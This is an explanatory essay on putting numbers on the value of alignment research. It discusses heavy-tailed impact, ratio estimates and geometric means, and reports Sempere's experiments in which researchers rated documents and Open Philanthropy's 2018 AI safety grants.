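# Heavy-tailed impact and order-of-magnitude disagreement in valuing alignment research

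## What does it mean to put a number on a piece of alignment research?

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its outputs include papers, forum posts, software for inspecting models, and people trained with grant money. Funders often pay for all of these out of the same budget. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy put $1,245,000 into the 2018 class of its AI fellowship (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). Its other grants that year included $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley and $400,000 for a series of AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center (Sempere, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, 2022). To judge whether the seminars were a better use of money than the Berkeley research, a funder has to value both, even though they have very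 little in common.

Sempere (2020), in *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, gave two reasons for estimating the value of research. Funders could use estimates of finished work to direct money to the best of it, and predictions about work not yet done to pick the best projects in advance.

People who know the field disagree, sometimes enormously, about the value of a piece of research. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports that in the first of two small experiments from 2022, each with six participants, values for the same document sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. A gap that large could mean that the estimates are mostly noise. It is also compatible with a few pieces of research really accounting for most of the value. To tell these two explanations apart, a reader needs some vocabulary and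 one simple model.

### Relative value, and compared with what

In an invented example, paper A introduces a method for catching a language model that deliberately gives false answers, and paper B reviews the existing methods and sorts out their terminology. An evaluator who judges A to be 30 times as valuable as B has given a relative value, which is a ratio with no unit. Statisticians call questions that ask for such a ratio graded or ratio comparisons, and the idea goes back to Thurstone in 1927, according to *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*.

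Evaluators use ratios because no good unit exists. *Relative value functions*, a proposal from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, rejects the "quality-adjusted research paper" as a unit because a paper on global health is very different from one on AI transparency, and neither is much like a book or a tweet. Ratios are also more stable when an evaluator's view of the big picture changes. If she comes to think that the future is ten times larger than she had supposed, the absolute values of A and B may both increase tenfold, but the ratio between them is still 30. An evaluator who wants absolute figures can add them later by estimating the absolute value of one item. One participant in Sempere's grants experiment estimated that a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reduces existential risk by 0.03%, and a chain of ratios from that year to each grant then gives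 every grant a value in the same unit.

A relative value still depends on the baseline each item is compared with. Suppose that another group was three months away from publishing A's method, while nobody else planned to write anything like B. An item's counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, so A's counterfactual value comes from giving the field the method three months sooner. Two evaluators could agree on all these facts and still give different ratios. One who counts everything that followed from A may keep the ratio of 30, while one who counts only the head start may say 2.

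Some participants in Sempere's first experiment were unsure what "value" meant, and he resolved to specify in future whether he wanted total value, counterfactual value or Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. For the grants, he asked for the counterfactual value of the grant rather than of the project. If another funder would have paid for paper A anyway, the grant for it may have achieved little, however good the paper. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* similarly complained that, in a question involving a 5% improvement in the US government's competence on AI risk, almost any clarification of the "5%" would change the answer drastically.

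The figure of 30 also depends on when the evaluator gives it. Suppose A's method had a one-in-ten chance of working before anyone ran the experiments, and that A would be worth 300 times as much as paper B if the method worked and nothing if it failed. A's ex ante value, before the results are known, is then 30 times B's, while its ex post value, once they are known, is either 300 times B's or zero. An evaluator who said 30 beforehand made no mistake in either case. Sempere asked for ex post values, on the grounds that estimating what one should have expected of a grant already made is more complicated and invites hindsight bias.

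### Orders of magnitude and the geometric mean

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, each order is one step, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Doubling is about 0.3 of an order, and paper A, at 30 times the value of paper B, is about 1.5 orders above it. The scale suits ratio judgements because it makes "ten times too high" and "ten times too low" errors of the same size. If the true value is 30, estimates of 300 and 3 are each off by one order, but on an ordinary scale the first is off by 270 and the second by only 27.

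Averaging numbers on the logarithmic scale gives their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. The geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, halfway between them in orders of magnitude, whereas their ordinary average is 50.5.

Sempere first used the geometric mean to reconcile one person's answers with each other. An evaluator comparing A with B directly might say that A is worth 25 times as much. If she compares both with a third item, the answers might multiply out to 5 × 4 = 20, and a route through two other items might give 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 (the numbers come from his appendix). The three results should agree but don't, so she values A at their geometric mean, the cube root of 25 × 20 × 60, or about 31 times B. The same operation combines different people's estimates. If three evaluators put A at 3, 30 and 3,000 times B, their geometric mean is about 65. The ordinary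 average is 1,011, about a third of the highest estimate.

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, which is a practical problem because research can do harm. Some of the grant estimates in Sempere's second experiment were negative, which invalidated his geometric means. A ratio can also hide the sign. *Relative value functions* points out that two people may agree that one project has three times the effect of another, while one thinks both projects are beneficial and the other thinks both are harmful.

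### Heavy tails, lognormals and power laws

Adult height clusters around a typical value. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that the tallest and shortest men in the record books measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of only 4.8. Height is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, or bell curve. When QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* draws a million numbers from a normal distribution, the largest is 4.9 and the smallest −4.9. Wealth, by contrast, is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outliers hold a large share of the total. Newman's fit to the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003 implies, if extended to a whole population, that the richest 20% own about 86% of all wealth.

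The lognormal distribution is one of two heavy-tailed distributions that come up constantly in arguments about research. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which happens when many independent factors multiply. The value of paper A, for example, might be the product of the chance that its method works, the number of developers who adopt it and the harm each of them then avoids. If any one of these is ten times larger, so is the value. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), outcomes tend to have heavy tails when they come from multiplying factors and thin tails when they come from adding them.

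A lognormal's tail gets heavier as its spread increases. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, the top 1% of items hold about 12% of the total. At one order of magnitude they hold 49%, and at two orders 99%. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need*, proposes a measure of fat-tailedness from 0 (the bell curve) to 1 (the extreme), partly to make sense of how differently the lognormal behaves at different variances.

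The other shape is the power law, whose upper tail falls as a fixed power of size. With the exponent that Newman estimates for American fortunes, every tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the number of people above it by a factor of about 13, however high the threshold already is. Under a lognormal, each further tenfold rise eventually cuts the number by more than the last one did, so very large outliers are rarer. The difference matters a great deal for the largest success in a portfolio, but data seldom show which shape is correct. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that one can rarely be certain that a quantity follows a power law, and can usually say only that the observations are consistent with one.

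For most purposes it is better to ask how heavy the tail is than which family it belongs to. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people*, reviewed data on performance across many fields and found that the top 1% account for anything from 4% to over 80% of the total. Their examples show how little the label alone conveys:

- Among cooks and others in medium-complexity jobs, whose output follows a bell curve, the top 1% produce 3.7% of the total.
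- Among scientists with long careers, the most prolific 1% write 4.0% of the papers, and this distribution counts as heavy-tailed.
- Among companies funded by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, the top 1% hold more than four-fifths of the market value.

Max Daniel's *Collection of existing material on ‘impact being heavy-tailed’* explains that mathematicians disagree on the definition of "heavy-tailed", and that the lognormal distribution qualifies under some definitions but not others. A claim that research impact is heavy-tailed should therefore include a number, such as the share of total impact that comes from the top 1% of items, and describe which items were counted. Adding ten thousand forgotten forum comments to a list of alignment papers would raise the top 1%'s share, even though the impact of each paper stayed the same.

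The claim should also include the date at which value is judged. In an example from 80,000 Hours, lottery winnings are heavy-tailed even though every ticket had the same chance beforehand. Papers could likewise differ greatly in value once their impact is known, yet be hard to tell apart in advance.

### An estimate as true value times error

The model treats an estimate as the true value multiplied by an error. If A is really worth 30 times B and an evaluator overshoots tenfold, she says 300; if she undershoots tenfold, she says 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

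log(estimate) = log(true value) + log(error)

In the first case, that is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) builds its analysis of research valuations on this equation. Each answer is a true ratio times an error, so its logarithm is the difference between the two items' log values plus noise, and ordinary linear regression can estimate those values. With one item's value fixed at 1, the regression gives a value for every other item, provided that a chain of comparisons links them all.

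Over a whole list of items, if the errors are independent of the true values, the variances add:

Var(log estimate) = Var(log true value) + Var(log error)

Suppose the true values of a set of papers have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the estimates of those values have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The variances sum to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the papers look more unequal than they are. The reliability of the estimates, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between papers, is 0.5.

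Independence is a strong assumption. An evaluator who avoids extreme numbers will underrate the best papers and overrate the worst, so her estimates may be less spread out than the true values. Evaluators can also share errors. If they all read the same glowing review of paper A and overrate it tenfold, they will agree perfectly on a wrong value. Estimates can therefore be highly consistent and still have low validity, which is the degree to which they track the value they are supposed to measure.

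The model also assumes that each item has one true value. In Moss's version for several raters, each rater has a noisy private opinion of that value, and their answers add more noise. He concedes that raters with different ideas about counterfactuals may be estimating different things. If one rater estimates the total value of paper A and another estimates the value of having it three months earlier, the model treats the difference between their answers as error.

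### Value range and disagreement

"The estimates span six orders of magnitude" can refer to an evaluator's value range, which is the distance between the least and most valuable items on her own scale, or to between-evaluator disagreement, which is the distance between different people's values for the same item. In the model, the value range reflects both real differences between items and the evaluator's errors. Disagreement about an item reflects only the errors that the evaluators do not share, because the item's true value cancels out. If two evaluators make independent errors of one order of magnitude each, their values for an item will differ by 1.1 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 13, regardless of how much the items differ in true value.

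Either quantity can be large while the other is small. In the table below, two invented evaluators, Ana and Ben, value a forum comment and the two papers relative to one week of an experienced researcher's time, which they both set at 1.

| | Ana, case 1 | Ben, case 1 | Ana, case 2 | Ben, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Paper B | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Paper A | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
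| Value range (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Disagreement on each item (orders of magnitude) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

In case 1, Ana and Ben both think paper A is worth a million forum comments, and their valuations of each item differ by at most a factor of two. In case 2, neither sees much difference between the three items, but Ben values each 1,000 times as highly as Ana does.

The disagreement in case 2 depends on the choice of reference. If Ana and Ben measured everything against paper B instead, both would say 0.5, 1 and 2. They differ only over how the whole group compares with a week of research time. A funder can ignore that difference when choosing between A and B, but not when deciding whether to pay for papers at all. When the reference is on the list, as it was in Sempere's first experiment, disagreement on the reference item is automatically zero, and disagreement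 on any other item cannot exceed the sum of the two evaluators' value ranges.

The two quantities constrain each other in one way. If one person's values for a list span more orders of magnitude than another's, the two must disagree on at least one item by at least half the difference between the spans. Sempere reports that one participant's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and another's 12.6, so the two were at least 3.75 orders apart on some document, a factor of more than 5,000, though we can't tell which document from the ranges alone.

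## How far apart were six researchers who valued the same fifteen documents?

In 2020 and 2021, Sempere drew up his own scales of research value, on which a good blog comment and a foundational paper lie about six orders of magnitude apart. One person's scale couldn't show whether other informed people would give the same works similar values, so he turned to a group. He originally hoped to pool the group's estimates into a shared unit of research value. Forecasters could then have predicted how much the group would value a new project, and funders could have paid for it accordingly. The plan relied on the members giving roughly consistent answers, but when he published the results in March 2022, he reported that their answers were not consistent.

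### Six raters, fifteen documents

The raters were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. All six were researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Sempere chose people he held in high regard. He expected the group to steer several million dollars in grants over the years, partly by advising funds. Each rater spent one to two hours on the task.

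The fifteen documents were extremely varied:

- Five were short or practical items from the EA world: a forum comment about setting up a charity, a wiki stub on the Center for Election Science, a post proposing coal seam fires as a cause for donors, a forum question about useful low-information priors, and a database of organisations that work on existential risk and the long-term future.
- Four were longer pieces: *Reversals in Psychology*, which lists well-known findings that later studies failed to confirm; a model of when a movement should spend its money; a set of shallow evaluations of organisations concerned with the long-term future; and an essay on motivated reasoning in effective altruism.
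- Three were papers or research programmes: a paper on Goodhart's law, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute.
- The last three were famous works: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory.

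*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) was the reference item, with a value fixed at 1. It classifies the ways in which a metric that helps to improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people push it too far. Sempere chose it because he thought it very good but not unattainably so, and because its value was somewhere near the middle of the list.

### How the app collected the ratios

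Fifteen documents make 105 pairs, too many to compare in a session of an hour or two. Sempere's app therefore used merge sort, a standard algorithm that sorts documents into short lists and merges these into longer ones, comparing only the documents at the front of two lists at each step. According to *Utility Tools* (2022), a code package that Sempere released three months later, the sorting function works from the answers collected so far and returns a pair when it needs a comparison the user hasn't made. The user then enters how many times as valuable one document is as the other, such as 10 or 0.01. Leech and Sevilla each finished after about three dozen comparisons.

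Merge sort never asks for a comparison whose direction already follows from earlier answers, so no participant could value A above B, B above C, and C above A. Because the method ruled out such cycles, their absence is no evidence of how consistent anyone's judgement was. Moss, who reanalysed the data in October 2022, saw no statistical reason for the restriction.

The sizes of the ratios could still contradict each other, and sometimes they contradicted the ranking too. Sevilla valued the Global Priorities Institute's agenda at 1.1 times the Goodhart paper. But he also valued *Reversals in Psychology* at three times the agenda and only twice the Goodhart paper, which would make the Goodhart paper worth 1.5 times the agenda.

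### Turning the ratios into a scale

To place a document on one person's scale, Sempere found every chain of comparisons from it to the reference item that rose at every step or fell at every step. He multiplied the ratios along each chain, then took the geometric mean of the products. In his example, products of 60, 20 and 25 gave a value of about 31.

The three answers in that example are fairly close. Leech's real answers about the motivated reasoning essay were not:

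- Comparing the two directly, he put the Goodhart paper at 10 times the essay.
- He put the spending model at 5 times the essay and the Goodhart paper at 10 times the spending model, which makes 50.
- He put the coal seam post level with the spending model, but the Goodhart paper at 10,000 times the coal seam post. This chain gives 5 × 1 × 10,000 = 50,000.

The geometric mean of 10, 50 and 50,000 is about 290. Without the third chain, it would be 22. The comparison with the coal seam post therefore makes the essay look 13 times less valuable relative to the Goodhart paper, even though that comparison conflicts with two of Leech's other answers. The method weights every chain equally, so an odd answer that lies on many chains is counted many times. Moss instead fitted a regression, which counts each answer once and puts the Goodhart paper at roughly 20 times the essay's value.

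### Similar rankings on scales of very different length

Sempere judged the six rankings pretty consistent, but he noted a few exceptions. Moorhouse valued the database of organisations more highly than the others did, and the researchers disagreed considerably about *Reversals in Psychology*. Zhang ranked his own question about low-information priors fairly high, while Yagudin thought it had little value.

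The participants' scales differed much more in length. Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude from the least to the most valuable document, and Leech's spanned 12.6. The average across the six participants was 7.6. These figures measure the range of each participant's values, not how much the participants disagreed about a single document.

The document Moorhouse valued most is worth about 126,000 times the one he valued least, whereas on Leech's scale Shannon's paper is worth about four trillion forum comments. Some of that contrast comes from the way Sempere combined the answers. On the scale that Moss fitted to the same data, Leech's range shrinks to about 8.7 orders of magnitude, which makes his top document worth roughly 500 million forum comments. The minimum gap of 3.75 orders of magnitude between Leech and Moorhouse therefore reflects Sempere's method as well as the two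 researchers' opinions.

Leech did defend very long scales. In the comments under Sempere's post, Hauke Hillebrandt mentioned an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ in cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of five. Leech replied with a quick calculation that *Superintelligence* had 100,000 times as many readers as the wiki stub, a subject over 1,000 times as important, and 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying these gives a difference of 11 orders of magnitude. But Leech's answers in the app were not consistent with this estimate. The scale that Moss fitted to them puts the same two documents only about seven orders of magnitude apart.

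Moss was impressed by how well the six agreed overall. He measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two people give identical values and falls when their values differ in order, level or spread. The coefficient for the logarithms of the fitted values was 0.70 across the whole group. For individual pairs, it ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin.

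This kind of agreement is easy to achieve on a list that runs from a wiki stub to the founding paper of information theory. Suppose the documents' true values have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and each rater makes independent errors with a standard deviation of one order. The expected agreement equals the reliability of the estimates, 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the same raters, with the same errors, valued a list whose true values varied by only half an order, agreement would drop to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Funders mostly choose among proposals that have already passed some screening, so the second list is more realistic for them. Raters with a coefficient of 0.70 on Sempere's documents could therefore agree very poorly on a shortlist.

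### Disagreement on single comparisons

Sempere released the raw answers with his results. Leech and Sevilla's answers show typical disagreement, because their agreement in Moss's analysis was 0.72, the median of the fifteen possible pairings. They answered 24 of the same questions, and the table below gives their answers to seven. A number below 1 means the rater thought the first document less valuable than the second.

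| Value of the first document relative to the second | Leech | Sevilla | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki stub / forum comment | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* / Goodhart paper | 10 | 33 | 3 |
| *Superintelligence* / Global Priorities Institute agenda | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Shannon's paper / *Superintelligence* | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Spending model / *Reversals in Psychology* | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
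| Goodhart paper / coal seam post | 10,000 | 12.5 | 800 |
| Global Priorities Institute agenda / *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | 100 | 0.05 | 2,000 |

Over all 24 questions, the median gap between the researchers' answers was a factor of ten, and on six questions it was a factor of 100 or more. On five questions, they disagreed about which document was better. One of these compared two documents from the middle of the list, the Global Priorities Institute's agenda and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Leech valued the agenda at ten times as much as the paper, while Sevilla valued it at a tenth as much.

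The gap is largest for *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Leech valued the Institute's agenda at 100 times Kahneman's bestseller, while Sevilla valued the bestseller at 20 times the agenda. Sevilla explained that the book had reached more people and synthesized its field well. Leech gave no reason for that answer, but he guessed elsewhere that only about 200 people had read the agenda, so he can't have been overestimating its readership by much.

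The valuations of *Reversals in Psychology* were about as far apart. Sevilla valued it at twice the Goodhart paper. Leech, who wrote it, valued it at about a thousandth of the Goodhart paper on Moss's fitted scale, more than three orders of magnitude below Sevilla's valuation. Zhang ranked his own forum question high and his essay on motivated reasoning on the low side of the group. Three works by two authors are too few to conclude much about whether people overrate their own work in general, but that doesn't seem to explain the spread here.

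### How consistent was each rater?

Some of the disagreement between people could be noise in each person's answers. Sempere gives an example from Yagudin, who valued document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which implies that M is worth 400 times J. When Yagudin compared M with J directly, he put it at only 33 times. Sevilla's answers contain a wider gap. He valued *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* at 33 times the Goodhart paper and *Reversals in Psychology* at 1.5 times *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which implies that *Reversals in Psychology* is worth about 50 times the Goodhart paper. When he compared those two directly, he valued *Reversals in Psychology* at twice the Goodhart paper.

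Moss gave each participant an inconsistency score, which measures how far their answers typically fall from the ratios implied by their own fitted scale. Converted from natural logarithms, the scores correspond to a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 for Zhang, Sevilla and Yagudin; 2.5 for Gooen; 2.8 for Moorhouse; and 9 for Leech.

Leech's score is surprising, since Sempere had described him as generally consistent and said he was making a special effort to be. A few answers account for the score, and when Moss removed four outlying ones, Leech's typical error fell to 2.4, in line with everyone else's. The two worst outliers were a factor of 10,000 between the Goodhart paper and the coal seam post, and a factor of 1,000 between the spending model and *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where his other answers imply about 5. Moss also advised participants not to try to be consistent. If a person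 remembers earlier answers and works out the matching ratio, the judgement isn't independent, and the errors don't cancel out as they should.

As a result, even one person's valuation of one document can be very uncertain. The regression's 95% confidence interval for Leech's valuation of Shannon's paper spans three orders of magnitude, from 135 to 150,000 times the value of the Goodhart paper.

But inconsistency seems to explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose Leech and Sevilla had agreed on the value of every document, and their answers differed only because of errors as large as Moss's scores indicate. If those errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their answers to a shared question would differ by a median factor of about five, or a little over two with Leech's outliers removed. The actual median was ten. This is a rough calculation for one pair of people, but it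 suggests that they also disagreed about what the documents were worth.

### What were the raters valuing?

The answers reflect the confusion over what "value" meant. Sempere's summary calls the estimates relative counterfactual values, but the reasons Sevilla typed into the app show that he used several standards. He preferred *Reversals in Psychology* to the Goodhart paper because it had reached more people, and the Goodhart paper to the coal seam post because its contribution was harder to replace. He preferred the question about low-information priors to the wiki stub because he had learned more from it, and the essay on motivated reasoning to the stub because it was better for the movement's culture.

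Each of these is a sensible reason to value a document, but using different reasons for different pairs is likely to produce inconsistent ratios. If A is valued above B for its readership and B above C for its originality, those two ratios don't determine the ratio between A and C. The regression treats the inconsistency as random error, even though Sevilla may have answered each question carefully.

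Sevilla also said that he hadn't engaged enough with the spending model to evaluate it. When he compared it with the coal seam post, he had no idea which would be more useful to him, and he gave a ratio of 1.1. In the data, such an answer looks the same as a considered judgment that two documents are almost equal. Zhang objected more generally in the comments that he had very little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research he hadn't thought about deeply.

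Participants spent an hour or two on three dozen comparisons. That left two to three minutes for each, hardly enough to recall what a paper was about, let alone to work out who used it and what they would have done otherwise. Sempere thought participants would likely have been more consistent if they had spent longer, so he was reluctant to draw strong conclusions. He suspected that funders' preferences are equally inconsistent and that funders disagree just as widely, but this was a guess, and he tested no funders as such.

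The experiment is also only loosely about alignment research. The Goodhart paper is the only technical alignment paper on the list, and *Superintelligence* is a general book about the risks of advanced AI. Most of the other documents are about effective altruism, psychology or information theory. To value Shannon's paper, a researcher has to guess how soon somebody else would have invented information theory and whether the world is better for having had it earlier. Those questions are far harder than the ones most alignment papers raise, so people who compared only alignment papers might differ by smaller factors. They might also agree less about the ranking, because the papers would be closer in value.

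### Noise reduction or "garbage in, garbage out"

Sempere offered two interpretations of his results. In the first, each researcher knows something about the value of research, but every individual assessment is noisy and incomplete. Asking the same person for several comparisons and then pooling several people's answers should bring the result closer to the truth. In the second, the exercise is "garbage in, garbage out". One might have expected respected researchers to have fairly stable intuitions about relative value, but if they don't, pooling their answers won't make the result reliable. He didn't choose between the two, but he had become more sceptical that either an individual's estimate or the group's could serve as a good best guess. He wanted better ways to elicit and combine estimates before building any forecasting system on them.

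The data support the first reading for the coarse differences. The six researchers worked separately and produced similar rankings, which would be very unlikely if their answers contained no information. They may still have shared some mistakes, because they had read many of the same things and moved in the same circles.

The second reading looks stronger for the finer differences. A typical pair of raters differed by a factor of ten on the median question and sometimes disagreed about which of two works was better. Pooling their estimates can reduce the noise from erratic answers, but it can't do much about a rater who hasn't read the document or two raters who mean different things by "value". In those cases, the average may be precise and still not measure what the funder wanted to know.

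Sempere thought the elicitation could borrow from the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Participants would first make their estimates alone and adjust them until they were more consistent. They would then explain their estimates to each other, and the results would be combined at the end. As an alternative, he considered having one central authority think hard about the value of different projects and publish more coherent comparisons. Either approach would take more work than the first experiment.

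Leech expected discussion to bring the ratings closer together. He thought large divergences probably came from a disagreement about values or from a crucial fact that only some raters knew, such as how many buyers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had read it. Since it is hard for one person to think of every relevant fact, he proposed that the group discuss the documents with the most divergent ratings and then rate them again. Another commenter warned that evaluators who share information may weigh each other's criticisms more heavily than their praise, and so become too conservative about funding. Leech accepted the risk and suggested keeping the original ratings, so that the size of each change would show how fragile the first estimate had been. He also recognized that agreement reached this way could mislead, because participants might differ in persuasiveness, openness to persuasion, or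 status.

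## Did a second method and a discussion bring evaluators of AI safety grants together?

In September 2022, Sempere published a second experiment, which tried two remedies for the inconsistency he had found in the first. Each participant valued the same items by two methods, and the group then discussed its disagreements and estimated again. The items were the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. They were much closer to alignment research than Kahneman's bestseller or Shannon's paper, and old enough for people to know something about the results.

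Four of the six participants (Leech, Sevilla, Yagudin and Gooen) had also valued the fifteen documents, so the second experiment adds evidence on new questions, but mostly from the same people. The other two were Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, and someone who chose to stay anonymous. All six were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted.

| Grant | Amount | Category |
|---|---|---|
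| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | Influence-seeking |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | Influence-seeking |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | Prosaic alignment research |
| Oxford University, research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 | AI governance |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | Influence-seeking |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, scholarships | about $159,000 | Abstract alignment research |
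| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retraining programme | $150,000 | Abstract alignment research |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | Clarity-seeking |
| Stanford University, machine learning security research | $100,000 | Prosaic alignment research |

"Prosaic" research deals with AI systems built by roughly today's methods, and "clarity-seeking" work tries to improve people's understanding of where AI is heading. Sempere left the scholarships out of his list of grants but included them in his results. The amount for them is Open Philanthropy's estimate, because tuition costs and exchange rates were uncertain. The nine grants total about $4.1 million.

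Participants estimated the relative, ex post, counterfactual value of each grant rather than the value of the project it funded. If the project could have found money elsewhere, the grant's value might come from the influence the funder gained or from helping to start a new field.

The work took each person two to three hours, in five steps:

1. They read a briefing on the grants and the instructions.
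2. They compared pairs of grants in the app from the first experiment, and then filled in a "hierarchical tree" of estimates.
3. They looked at the two sets of results side by side and gave their own best guess.
4. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour, concentrating on the points where they disagreed.
5. They gave a revised guess by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants.

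Not everybody completed all five. One participant used only the app before joining the discussion, and another missed the discussion and read the notes instead. So only four people gave a best guess, took part in the discussion and then guessed again.

### The same person, two methods

This time the app accepted ranges. An answer of "1 to 10" stood for a lognormal distribution with a 90% chance of a value between 1 and 10.

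In the tree method, a participant first compared the grants in each category with one reference grant from that category, and then compared the five categories with one year of Paul Christiano's work. For example, the participant valued the fellowship and the Wilson Center seminars relative to the Berkeley grant, and then gave another number relating that category to Christiano's year of work. This takes nine numbers for nine grants, which is the minimum. Only one chain of ratios connects any two grants, so the answers can't contradict each other, even if the evaluator is careless. But a mistake about a category affects every grant in it, so an evaluator who overrates the influence-seeking category tenfold overrates its three grants tenfold.

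Sempere could find contradictions only by comparing the tree with the app. For each person and grant, he checked whether the 90% intervals from the two methods overlapped. Five people had used both methods on nine grants, and he was surprised that 19 of the 45 pairs of intervals did not overlap. One participant's intervals failed to overlap for six grants, and another's for only one. The Stanford grant had the most mismatches, at four out of five.

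Even careful evaluators would produce a few mismatches, but 19 is too many. A well-calibrated 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, so the chance that at least one of two such intervals misses is at most 20%. If both contain the true value, they must overlap. Well-calibrated evaluators would therefore average at most nine mismatches in 45, less than half the actual number. This bound is only a rough guide, partly because one bad number in a tree can cause several mismatches. The software may have caused some of the others, since Sempere combined the app's answers with a geometric mean, which broke down when a value was negative. But the most likely explanation is that people's ranges were much too narrow. Sempere thought so too, noting that many spanned only one order of magnitude.

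### One participant's comparisons

Sevilla's 20 comparisons in the app show how answers that each look sensible can conflict. He valued the fellowship at 100 to 1,000 times the grant to Ought, a research group, because the fellows seemed to have produced more relevant research. He then valued the Oxford grant at 20 to 50 times the fellowship, because its work was more directly relevant and less likely to have happened without the money. Together, these answers imply that the Oxford grant was worth at least 2,000 times the Ought grant, but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 100 to 1,000.

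Sevilla valued the fellowship and the Oxford grant each at 100 to 1,000 times the grant to Ought, which suggests that the two were about equal. But he also valued one at at least 20 times the other. He gave the range of 100 to 1,000 in four of his 20 comparisons, and may have meant it partly as "far better" rather than as a ratio that could be multiplied. He ranked the three grants consistently but lacked a stable sense of how large the gaps were, and nobody gets much practice at telling a factor of 300 from a factor of 10,000.

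In another of Sevilla's answers, the order of two grants depends on whether his range is summarised by its median or its mean. He thought that Cohen's work would be harder to replace than the Oxford group's, but that the Oxford group was doing more. He valued the scholarships at 0.01 to 10 times the Oxford grant. The median of that lognormal distribution is about 0.3, so the Oxford grant looks three times as valuable. The long upper tail raises the mean to 2.9, so the scholarships look almost three times as valuable. The app recorded the mean, but Sevilla had not chosen between the two measures.

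### Most of the value in one grant

After seeing their two sets of results, participants gave best guesses of the grants' relative value, which Sempere rescaled to add up to 100. One participant gave 71 to the Oxford grant and 21.2 to the scholarships, which left 7.8 for the other seven grants. Many other participants also put most of the value on a single grant, and participants widely considered some grants close to worthless. Sempere compared the shape to an 80/20 distribution, though a bit flatter.

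These shares are for whole grants of very different sizes. He had asked for total value, reasoning that anyone who wants cost-effectiveness can divide by the cost afterwards. The participant who gave 71 to Oxford valued that grant at 3.3 times the scholarships, but it cost 2.7 times as much, so the two are nearly equal per dollar. The other seven grants took 86% of the money, and by this person's estimates the top two achieved about 70 times as much per dollar as those seven.

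Participants also disagreed about the extent to which a grant could have negative value, which may have been partly because they defined zero differently. Sempere meant zero to be the value of a grant with no further effects on the world, regardless of what else the money could have funded, but he didn't say so explicitly. If two evaluators have the same opinion of a mediocre grant, but only one subtracts what the funder could have achieved elsewhere, that evaluator will give it a negative value and the other will give it a small positive one.

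The ranges were ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator thinks a research direction has an 80% chance of being misguided and useless. She could multiply her estimate by 0.2 and report a narrow range around this expected value, or she could report a wide range, with most of the probability near zero and some far higher. A commenter on the results pointed out that the instructions didn't specify which to do. Sempere couldn't remember making this clear, and thought the ambiguity might partly explain why the ranges were so narrow.

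### How close were they after the discussion?

The final estimates struck Sempere as fairly concordant, mainly because the participants' intervals now overlapped. For the Oxford grant, the six intervals were:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, which is compatible with a consensus that the grant provided about half of the total value, but also with substantial disagreement. A range from 0.1 to 1,000 covers four orders of magnitude and would overlap with nearly any positive answer. The person who wrote −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, while the person who wrote 48 to 90 was almost sure it had provided around half of the value or more. Their ranges overlap by six units, but it would be odd to say that these two people agreed.

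The overlap test is informative mostly when it fails, because intervals may overlap simply by being wide. The 19 mismatches matter because two narrow intervals that don't overlap are in conflict.

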